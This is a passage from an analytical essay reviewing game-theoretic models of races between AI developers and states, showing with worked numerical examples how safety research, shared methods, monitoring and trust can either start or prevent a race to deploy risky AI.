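| 70% | 40 | −300 | −260 | Deploy |
| 90% | 340 | −100 | 240 | Deploy |

When π is between 2% and 80%, deployment happens anyway, and research changes only what it is worth. Raising π from 50% to 90% makes the two sides better off by 1,000 in total, with no offsetting change in behaviour. Research does harm only when it takes π past 2%, because competition has already removed almost all of the restraint that research could otherwise weaken. For example, an improvement from 1% to 10% leads to a deployment that leaves the two sides 1,760 worse off.

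These gains depend on when the research happens. If a system becomes technically possible only after researchers have raised π to 90%, the racers deploy a system that is 90% safe. But if they could have deployed it when π was only 2%, they would not have waited for more research. In this model, safety research is therefore most useful before anyone can build the dangerous system.

Faster research also brings deployment forward. When the winner takes everything, the racers deploy as soon as πV reaches I, which happens when π is I/V. With a constant prize of 500, that threshold is 2% however quickly researchers learn, so doubling the learning rate only gets the racers there in half the time.

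The result is better if the prize starts small and grows. Suppose it starts at 5 and grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Tan lets the prize vary at random, but steady growth makes the effect easier to see.

| Learning rate | Years until deployment | Prize at deployment | π at deployment | Expected cost to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 83% | 172 |
| λ = 0.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 95% | 51 |
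| λ = 0.4, same date as before | 8.8 | 12.1 | 97% | 29 |

Doubling the learning rate here brings deployment forward by more than a year but still removes most of the expected cost. The reduction is about 15% smaller than it would have been if the racers had kept to the original date.

### When one side thinks itself safer

The loss cancels only if the risk is the same whoever deploys. Suppose a developer believes that its own system is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following by

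π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the loss that a developer expects to prevent by deploying before a more dangerous rival. The premium lowers the developer's preemption threshold to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a safety lead of one percentage point is worth 10, which cancels the cost of deploying and lowers the threshold to zero. In general, this takes a lead of I/D, so if D were 10,000, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The size of the catastrophe matters again, but a larger one now encourages deployment, and the developer that fears a catastrophe most has the strongest reason to deploy first.

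Nobody can measure the safety of a frontier system to within one percentage point, so a developer could easily believe it had a one-point safety lead without good evidence. Two rivals could each believe they are ahead. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as versions of this reasoning, since each has justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. The statements fit the model, but they can't show how much the belief affected any decision, because a company that wanted to race for profit could say the same.

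The premium also affects Tan's view of "warning shots", disasters serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. In the model, a warning shot that only raises estimates of D has no effect on evenly matched rivals and speeds up rivals who each think they are safer than the other, though some people expect warning shots to make governments and companies more careful. A warning shot might also lower rivals' estimates of π, but at a prize of 500, evenly matched rivals would stop racing only if those estimates fell below 2%.

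Safety research could create a real lead as well as an imagined one. In a footnote, Tan allows developers to choose their own spending on safety research, in which case the one that spends more earns the premium. Tan says companion work develops this version of the model in full, but that work does not appear to be publicly available as of early October 2026.

### Sharing safety research or keeping it private

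The same term can also hold a developer back. If a developer accepts that its rival is safer, its premium is negative, so it needs a larger prize to prefer leading to following. Tan doesn't pursue this case, but it affects whether a developer should share its safety research.

Suppose developer A has found a better safety method, so its system is now 90% safe while developer B's is 80% safe. The table shows how large the prize must be before each developer would rather lead than follow, with I = 10, D = 1,000 and S = 0.

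| What the developers know | A's threshold | B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both know that A is at 90% and B is at 80% | Any prize | 137.5 |
| Each believes that it is at 90% and its rival is at 80% | Any prize | Any prize |
| A shares its method, and both know they are at 90% | 11.1 | 11.1 |

If the prize is 100 and both developers know that A is safer, B would rather follow A than lead. B wouldn't deploy alone either, because the prize is below its break-even threshold of 262.5. A therefore has no rival to preempt and can compare deploying with neither developer deploying. The prize is also below A's threshold of 122, so A holds back too. If A shares its method, each developer has a reason to deploy before the other, so sharing may start a race that the difference in safety had prevented.

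If the prize is 500, both developers would rather lead than follow, whether or not A shares. Sharing then cuts the risk from 20% to 10% when B deploys first. Sharing also helps if each developer wrongly believes it is the safer one, because it makes B's system safer and gives both developers an accurate view of the risk.

In this example, A has a case for secrecy only if the prize is between 11 and 122 and B accepts that its own system is more dangerous. A could try to persuade B by publishing safety evaluations while keeping its method private, but B might distrust evidence from a rival that gains from B's delay. People who describe AI as a winner-takes-all race usually have an enormous prize in mind, so sharing is mostly the better choice in this model.

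Gan models three labs competing during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the labs would then slow to the pace they would choose together, and the period would last 69 months instead of 18. Sharing safety methods does not end the contest, because the first lab to finish still wins the prize. Gan also notes that real open releases fall short of the ideal, since labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

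Cooperation can speed up a race if it makes the prize grow faster. Kapelko points out that pooling computing power or data raises the value of labs' systems but leaves the thresholds unchanged, so the labs reach the preemption threshold sooner and have less time for safety research. Safety funding can have the same effect when some of it pays for research that also makes systems more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

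A leading developer or state can also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping to it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

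States have shared safety technology with their rivals before. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* describes how the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, and complex ones with Russia from 1994 to 2007. The United States withheld complex technologies from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Ding argues that the sharing process and the technology's features matter, as well as the states' motives.

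The same is probably true of AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some safety research would expose secrets. For instance, a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may contain information that a government doesn't want its rival to have. Two states could more safely share a method for training models to be honest.

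### Would the rival really deploy?

Tan's result requires each side to assume that if it holds back, its rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. A small change to the payoffs shows how much depends on this assumption. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if you don't, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. With a winner-takes-all prize, deploying is better than holding back when V is above

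(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

This is Tan's preemption threshold when r is 1 and the break-even threshold when r is 0. The table shows how safe a system must be before a developer deploys it for a prize of 500.

| Chance that the rival deploys if you hold back | π needed before you deploy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 0% | 67% |

A 10% chance that the rival will also hold back is enough to raise the required level of safety from 2% to 18%. The catastrophe then deters developers from deploying the most dangerous systems, but not one with an 80% chance of failure. Safety research can also trigger a deployment again. If r is 90%, improving π from 10% to 20% leads the developer to deploy.

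A rival that would deploy later could also have a safer system by then. Suppose your system is 90% safe today, and your rival would deploy one that is 92% safe in six months. Letting the rival go first is then less risky than going first yourself, so the saviour premium is −20, and your preemption threshold rises from 11.1 to 33.3.

In the suicide region, as in the introduction's arms race with a shared loss, both sides would wait if each trusted the other to wait. Tan responds that the race has already begun, so a developer should treat its rival's acceleration as given. Tan uses this to explain why Tan's model differs from the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to race before the race starts.

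The economic theory of preemption gives a stronger answer. Suppose both sides expect the prize to rise above the break-even threshold next year. One will then deploy for profit and leave the other with the follower's loss. Each would therefore rather deploy slightly earlier, even at a small loss, than come second. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the preemption threshold.

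This unravelling starts only if the developers expect deployment to become profitable eventually. With a constant prize of 100 and π fixed at 0.9, deployment would never be profitable, and two developers who trusted each other could hold back indefinitely. If they expected research to raise π to 0.95, the break-even threshold would fall to 63, below the prize, and expecting to profit later could start a race now. The expectation of safety research can therefore lead developers to deploy a system sooner, before the research has made it safer.

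Knowing what a rival can do may stop each side from deploying ever earlier to preempt the other. According to Tan, if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years away from being able to deploy, the leader need not fear preemption and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. The benefit may not last, because a laggard that sees the leader getting close to deployment may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

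Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more optimistic about what rivals can do when each can see clearly what the other is doing. In their model, two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, and the danger comes only from advancing the most advanced system further. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

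If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will continue once the risk outweighs the gain from advancing while its rival stands still. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 6% and carry an 8% chance of disaster. Each firm would stop, knowing that its rival would see this and stop too. Safety research that cut the chance of disaster to 4% would lead both to continue.

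The shared loss deters these firms because stopping changes what the rival does. They also lose less by falling slightly behind, since their profits decline gradually, whereas the follower in Tan's winner-takes-all race gets nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's result no longer holds if firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, because a firm that stops could then fall far behind before its rival responds. There are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If firms also have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends this way. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

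Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives whose remarks fit their model better than Tan's. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are easy to make, but they describe a coordination problem, not a settled intention to deploy regardless of what others do.

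Gan's model falls between these two. When one lab slows to the pace the labs would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way. This reduces risk, but much less than a rule binding every lab would.

Pausing can reduce the risk of catastrophe even when a rival keeps racing, as long as the state that pauses still has a chance of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A system built by a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A state that pauses is slower but may still finish first, in which case its system is safe.

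In one of the paper's main settings, when the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of winning. Its pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, so the shared loss no longer cancels out when the state compares pausing with not pausing. The state prefers to pause alone if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival also pauses, this threshold is 1.6. Between the two thresholds, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

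In the same setting, research that made racing 95% safe would lower the first figure to 5.2 and raise the second to 2.9. A state would be more willing to pause alone, because in the model a racer gains speed by giving up safety, so a safer racer has less of a head start. But two states would find it harder to maintain a joint pause, because breaking it would be less dangerous.

A firm may also wait so that it can learn from a rival's deployment without taking the risk itself. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this motive may make firms wait too long, although a first-mover advantage can lead them to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. In Tan's model, the follower can't learn this way because a failure ruins both sides at once. By contrast, a company deciding whether to release an AI agent that might delete customers' files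 can watch a competitor's release go wrong and fix the fault in its own system first.

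## When a lower risk turns mutual restraint into a race

In Tan's model, the prospect of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter a side that is sure its rival will deploy. But two countries that have not yet committed themselves can avoid the catastrophe if both hold back. The RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon describes this earlier choice. In it, fear of the shared loss can keep both countries patient, so safety research that makes haste less dangerous can start a race.

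### Two countries and two speeds

In the model, each country chooses between a baseline path and an accelerated path without knowing the other's choice. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that holds back is still first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

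These rules give each country the following expected payoffs:

| | Rival on the baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

When the rival holds back, a country that accelerates improves its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also brings the cost c on itself. The dividing line is where the two are equal:

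(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c

If c is smaller than the left-hand side, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint. The game is then a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race.

### How research can start the race

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, which puts the dividing line at 0.2 × 80, or 16. The values of A, B and x are invented, as are the numbers in the other worked examples below. The table shows what one country can expect before and after two kinds of research.

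| | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 20, x = 0.3 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
| c = 12, x = 0.3 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| c = 12, x = 0.4 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 48 |

When the cost of haste, c, is 20, mutual restraint is stable because a country that broke it would get 56 instead of 60. If research cuts c by 40%, to 12, breaking restraint yields 64, so both countries accelerate and each ends up with 48, which is 12 less than under mutual restraint. If they had already been racing, the same research would have raised each country's payoff from 40 to 48.

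The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the countries were doing beforehand. We can't tell which game they are in just from seeing them race, because at c = 20, two countries that distrust each other race just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that although AI developers are plainly going fast, doing so is not clearly good for them, even from a selfish point of view.

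Even modestly successful research can do this damage, because any cut in c of more than 20% takes it below the threshold of 16. The damage is greatest just below the threshold, where each country loses almost 16 compared with restraint, and it shrinks as c falls further. The race never becomes better than restraint, however small c gets, because acceleration in this model only changes who wins. The countries share 120 in either case, and the race subtracts c from each country's share. Acceleration would have some value to both countries in a model where faster AI also cured diseases sooner.

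In the last row of the table, research also makes cutting corners less useful. A country that holds back alone now wins 40% of the time instead of 30%, perhaps because researchers have found a safety test that takes days instead of months. The line moves down to 0.1 × 80, or 8, and restraint is stable again at c = 12. Raising x to just above 0.35 would have been enough. In general, restraint remains stable if research reduces the advantage of cutting corners by at least the same proportion as it reduces the danger.

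Abraham and colleagues treat c as a fixed cost that both countries bear when AGI arrives, if either of them accelerated. We can read c as the expected cost of misalignment, (1 − π)D. With a D of 200 for each country, a c of 20 means a 10% risk and a c of 12 means a 6% risk, and the race starts when the risk falls below 8%. This reading assumes that a catastrophe would leave the prizes, A and B, intact. If a catastrophe also wiped them out, the threshold would be about 5.8%, and a fall to 6% would not quite start the race.

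The baseline path carries no such cost in the model. If it did, the countries would weigh the difference between the two paths' costs, and that difference would replace c in the dividing line. Suppose acceleration costs each country 20 and the baseline path costs each 6. The difference is 14, which is too small to sustain restraint. Research that cut only the baseline path's cost, to 2, would widen the difference to 18 and make restraint stable. One example is a long audit that an accelerating country would skip, since it makes systems safer only on the baseline path. Research that makes both paths safer by the same proportion narrows the difference.

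### How much trust restraint needs

If the rival accelerates, the cost of catastrophe, c, is part of a country's payoff whether it accelerates or holds back, so it cancels. Accelerating is then better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16 in the example, whether the catastrophe costs 20 or 20 million. This is Tan's result. Abraham and colleagues can allow deterrence where Tan does not because the countries in their model may also expect mutual restraint. In that case, c still makes breaking the restraint less attractive.

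A real government would be unsure what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability h, it expects to gain 16 by accelerating, but to lose an extra c if the rival would have held back. The expected extra loss is hc, so the government prefers restraint when h is above 16/c.

| Cost of acceleration to each country (c) | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
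| 160 | 10% |
| 40 | 40% |
| 20 | 80% |
| Below 16 | No level is enough |

Research can thus weaken restraint long before c reaches the dividing line. If c falls from 160 to 40, the countries are still in a coordination game, but each must be four times as confident that the other will show restraint for holding back to make sense.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the same relationship in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) a trust dilemma, in which states would rather hold back together than race, and race only if they believe others will. When mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race, each state can hold back with less confidence that the others will.

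In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, so it builds. If safety research cut the chance of losing control to 2%, the United States would build even if it saw only a 3% chance that China would. As its own technology becomes safer, a state that cares only about survival must trust its rival more before it will refrain from building.

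However, Katzke and Futerman describe two dangers besides loss of control. A state that sees its rival close to a decisive military advantage might attack its data centres before the project is finished. A successful project could also give the few people who control it enough power to end democracy at home. Alignment research does little to reduce either danger. Suppose building a superintelligence also carried an independent 10% risk of a ruinous war. Cutting the chance of losing control from 10% to 2% would reduce the total risk only from 19% to about 12%, and much of the reason for restraint would remain.

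Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that cooperation is achievable depends on inspection. States often reject arms control because monitoring intrusive enough to reassure a rival may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor than most AI, since it would need the largest data centres and would be separate from the civilian economy. They also expect states to accept some loss of secrecy because the danger is so great. Safety research that reduces the danger makes inspection harder, because inspectors must provide more confidence that rivals are complying, while states have less reason to let them in.

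The separation from the civilian economy now looks doubtful. Conitzer (2026) reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are starting to pursue systems that design better successors. Inspectors would probably have to look for this work inside companies that also sell ordinary AI products.

### When the countries choose again and again

Countries can change course as AGI gets closer, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose repeatedly. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive and the game continues. The countries might agree to stay on the baseline path until one of them breaks the agreement, after which both accelerate for good. If their income before AGI is the same on either path, this threat sustains restraint when

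c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The cheating country gains its advantage only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, which happens with probability 1 − p. It bears the cost c either way, because the race it started continues until AGI arrives.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the value of c below which restraint fails drops from 16 to 1.6. Research that cut c from 20 to 12 would then leave restraint intact. At c = 12, the agreement fails only if AGI has more than a 75% chance of arriving before the other country can respond. A round is in effect the time a country takes to notice cheating and speed up, so faster detection helps restraint survive a fall in risk.

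The threat is weakest when AGI is near. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because a country could break out too easily and a lead of months might be permanent. In the model, a low p weakens the threat and a lasting lead increases A − B. Safety research may therefore do little harm to restraint while AGI is distant but undermine it as AGI approaches.

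Abraham and colleagues also find that when countries commit to one path from the start and can't punish each other, restraint is easier to sustain if the baseline path yields more income before AGI arrives. With c at 12 and a 10% chance of arrival in each round, the baseline path would have to yield at least 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone to sustain restraint. Commercial AI developers probably face the opposite situation, since a faster developer has better products to sell before AGI arrives.

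Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the RAND example, cutting the gap between A and B from 80 to 40 would lower the line from 16 to 8, so research that brought c down to 12 would no longer start a race. If the rival were certain to respond at once, a country would be choosing between mutual restraint and a mutual race, and would prefer restraint at any c above zero.

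Root is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his model of the United States and China, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both sides choose to sabotage each other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Shared risks could make cooperation possible in his model. These include misuse and proliferation as well as misalignment, so research that removed the danger of misalignment would remove only part of the reason to cooperate.

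### How high the risk has to be

People who think an agreement is impossible often say the risk of disaster is too low to make states hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a social media post by Hunter Ash, who argues that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so nobody can keep it in reserve as a deterrent. In his view, deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

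*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies with a model in which the payoff is zero if nobody builds. A side that builds alone gains V if its system is aligned and loses D if it isn't. Building alone is therefore a bad choice when the risk is above

V / (V + D)

This critical risk is the break-even threshold from the introduction, expressed as a level of risk and assuming that deployment has no cost. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the risk is above this threshold, but the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the risk falls below it. The critical risk is 50% if the catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more.

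The next table uses V = 100 and D = 900. In the essay's main version, the winner takes its gain from the loser, so the loser of a safe race gets −100. The last column shows a version in which the loser gets zero.

| Risk of catastrophe | Build alone | Both race, loser gets −100 | Both race, loser gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −100 | −180 | −140 |
| 12% | −20 | −108 | −64 |
| 8% | 20 | −72 | −26 |
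| 4% | 60 | −36 | 12 |

Research that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% makes it worthwhile to build alone, which ends any restraint. In the main version, both sides are then worse off than if nobody had built, and further research can only reduce their loss. If the loser gets zero, a safe race creates some value, and both sides prefer racing to holding back once the risk falls below about 5.3%. Research then hurts both sides if it lowers the risk only to 8%, but helps them if it lowers the risk to 4%.

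The essay shows that Ash's 50% is far too high as a general rule, but its own figure of 10% is the lowest risk at which restraint can be stable, and only if each side is certain that the other will hold back. Each side would need to be 81% confident at a risk of 12%, and 44% confident at 20%. The penalty for losing does not affect the critical risk, as the essay notes, but it does affect how much trust is needed. If the penalty for coming second to an aligned system were 300 instead of 100, the confidence required at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%. Ash's fear of a secret project is a good objection because restraint depends on this trust.

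Nobody knows the ratio of D to V, and it may differ between companies and governments. One reader of the essay observed that rapid progress in AI could decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The author replied that government officials mostly ignore this possibility but that heads of AI companies might not. If the prospect of a much longer life made the value of a safe win a third as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the critical risk would be 25%, so a company might abandon restraint at a level of risk that still deterred a government.

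An estimate alone can remove a reason for restraint, as happened during the development of the atomic bomb. Some people working on the bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Before the first test, physicists calculated that the chance was small. Their work removed a reason for every country not to build the bomb, though it made the bomb no safer. It is impossible to know whether work on the bomb would have stopped if they had found that the chance was large.

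### When two racers are more dangerous than one

In the models so far, a second racer does not increase the danger. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters. Abraham and colleagues similarly use the same c whether one country accelerates or both do, and list this as an assumption that future work could change.

Suppose instead that each country loses 20 if one of them accelerates, as before, but 40 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates now gets 24 by holding back and 20 by joining in. It therefore holds back whatever the rival does, and both countries get 60 without having to trust each other. Then research halves the danger, so the losses fall to 10 and 20. A country now gets 66 by accelerating alone, 40 by joining a race and 34 by holding back alone. Both countries therefore race and get 40 each,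 even though deterrence was stronger before the research than in the original model.

Conitzer models the same issue as a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The outcome depends on the size of the risk, r. At r = 1/4, starting is beneficial. At r = 3/4, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 3/2, starting harms even the party that does it. If the two parties' risks aren't additive, the game at r = 3/2 becomes a stag hunt, the kind of coordination game described above.

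A simple set of payoffs reproduces this pattern. Suppose a party gains 1 by starting, but each party loses r, and the losses add up if both start. At r = 3/2, nobody starts and each gets 0. If research halves r to 3/4, both start and each gets 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. If research cuts r to 1/4, both start and each gets 0.5. Research that leads both to start makes them better off only if it brings r below 1/2, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

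If the two parties' costs don't add together, halving r to 3/4 leaves each party with a gain of 0.25. The research then does no harm, because each party receives its own benefit from starting and takes nothing from the other. The harm in the RAND example came from a contest over a fixed prize, while any harm here comes from each party ignoring the danger it adds for the other.

### A pause in each state's own interest

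Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. In their model from the previous section, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely determines whether both states pause whatever the other does, both race, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

In the paper's model, research that lowers the risk of racing also reduces the racer's head start, as if c had fallen and x had risen together in the RAND model. In the final column of the next table, the racer instead keeps its original head start. The results use the paper's equations and the same setting as the previous section.

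| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to a safe win | 15% risk | 5% risk, smaller head start | 5% risk, same head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pause if they trust each other | Race | Race |
| 4 | Pause if they trust each other | Pause if they trust each other | Race |
| 7 | Pause if they trust each other | Pause regardless | Pause if they trust each other |

Safety research makes a stable pause impossible when a catastrophe is only twice as bad as a safe win is good, but when it is seven times as bad, the same research lets the sides pause without having to trust each other. This benefit disappears if a side that races keeps its head start. In that case, a joint pause requires a catastrophe at least 6.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times before the research.

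A fall in risk can also lead a laggard to challenge a cautious leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused, and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. At a racing risk of 15%, both pause. At 5%, the leader still pauses but the laggard races, because at that risk it would race unless a catastrophe were at least about 5.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard then has an 18% chance of overtaking the leader, so the overall risk of catastrophe rises from zero to about 0.9%. The increase is small partly because the model assumes that a pausing state makes its system completely safe.

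States act on how much harm they think a catastrophe would do, and Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly see that harm as severe. Their evidence is expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government cares enough about avoiding a catastrophe to give up a lead, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. Safety research can also make governments think a catastrophe is less likely, even as they come to see it as more harmful.

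Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the danger and a way to verify compliance. Conitzer's experience at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests a shared assessment may be hard to reach. His working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. Everyone was sceptical about going ahead, but their conditions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to stopping AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they differed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes. Two governments that disagreed in this way could draw opposite conclusions from the same safety result about whether it was now safe to accelerate.

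## What happens when safety research speeds up

In the RAND model, research lowers the expected harm from haste once, and the countries then decide whether to race. In practice, safety research continues while developers build, so a firm that holds back can expect safety to improve while it waits. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down, pause and start again. In their other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop permanently.

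Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety limit rises at a constant rate, g, which is also between 0 and 1 and is outside the firms' control. The limit represents the state of alignment research, or how well institutions have prepared. If g is 0.5, each year of safety research makes another half-year of full-speed progress safe. Both firms are safe while the more advanced one stays at or below the limit. Above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

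While a firm races, its growing capability raises its own profits at an annual rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. When both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. In the examples below, α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. These numbers and the hazards are invented. The firms consider only their own lost profit as damage. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

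### When pacing beats racing

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where both firms stand. If the firms are level and below the limit, they race up to it, since this is safe, and then advance at speed g. If they are level and above the limit, they pause until the limit catches up, unless it is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, while the leader decides when to pause and wait for it.

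Suppose both firms start at the limit. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. A profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at a steady rate and is discounted at a higher rate, r, is worth 1 divided by the difference between the two rates:

Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race, their profits grow at the full α − β, but the constant hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

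Racing together: 1 / (r + hazard − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. With α − β at 0.2, the hazard needed falls from 0.10 a year at g = 0.5 to 0.02 a year at g = 0.9. The discount rate doesn't matter here.

This is a joint comparison, and neither firm can choose the joint outcome alone. Fudenberg and Koh therefore give separate conditions for equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same figure as in the joint comparison. Below it, pacing can't last, because a firm that starts level with its rival can always secure the racing payoff by racing. Racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is no more than

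(1 − g)α

This figure is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Either way it gives up some of its own growth, but when both slow, its rival's growth harms it less. A firm that slows alone also reduces the danger only while it is ahead, because the more advanced firm's capability determines the hazard.

| g | Hazard below which firms can't sustain pacing | Hazard above which racing is no longer an equilibrium |
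|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Between the two figures, both strategies are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the limit and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will pace once it catches up, the leader does better to wait for it. If the rival will race regardless, the leader does better to race at once, which earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit. Waiting for the rival and then racing earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less.

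Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening, as in the repeated RAND game, to race forever after any breach. When racing is itself an equilibrium, this threat works if and only if the firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

### A faster safety limit or a lower hazard

Safety research can make the limit rise faster or lower the hazard for firms above it. These have opposite effects on the firms' choice. If the hazard is 0.12 a year and g is 0.5, both pacing and racing are equilibria.

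| What research changes | Hazard | g | Equilibria | Chance of disaster in ten years if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.5 | Pacing or racing | 70% |
| Halves the hazard | 0.06 | 0.5 | Racing only | 45% |
| Makes the limit rise faster | 0.12 | 0.75 | Pacing only | 70% |
| Does both | 0.06 | 0.75 | Pacing or racing | 45% |

Halving the hazard lowers the chance of disaster within ten years from 70% to 45% for firms that were already racing. If firms were pacing at the limit, the same research raises that chance from zero to 45% because it makes racing worthwhile. Cutting the hazard by just over a sixth would be enough to end pacing. A faster limit makes pacing more attractive because firms give up only 5 percentage points of growth a year instead of 10.

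If the hazard is constant, the firms' choice depends on the hazard divided by 1 − g, where 1 − g is the amount by which safety research falls short of full-speed development. Research that halves the hazard therefore changes their incentives unless it also halves this shortfall.

It isn't always obvious which of the two effects a piece of research will have. A training method that makes the next generation of models reliably safe raises the limit. A monitor that sometimes stops a dangerous model before it does harm lowers the hazard for a firm that has gone past the limit, which makes going past it more attractive. But the same monitor would raise the limit if it let firms use a whole class of models without meaningful risk.

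Faster safety research can also bring firms back from beyond the limit. With a hazard of 0.12 and g at 0.5, two firms that are level with each other will pause for at most about seven months while safety catches up. If they are more than about four months of full-speed progress above the limit, they race instead, even when each expects the other to follow the pacing strategy. With g at 0.75, they are willing to wait more than two years, which is long enough to recover from being 20 months of progress above the limit.

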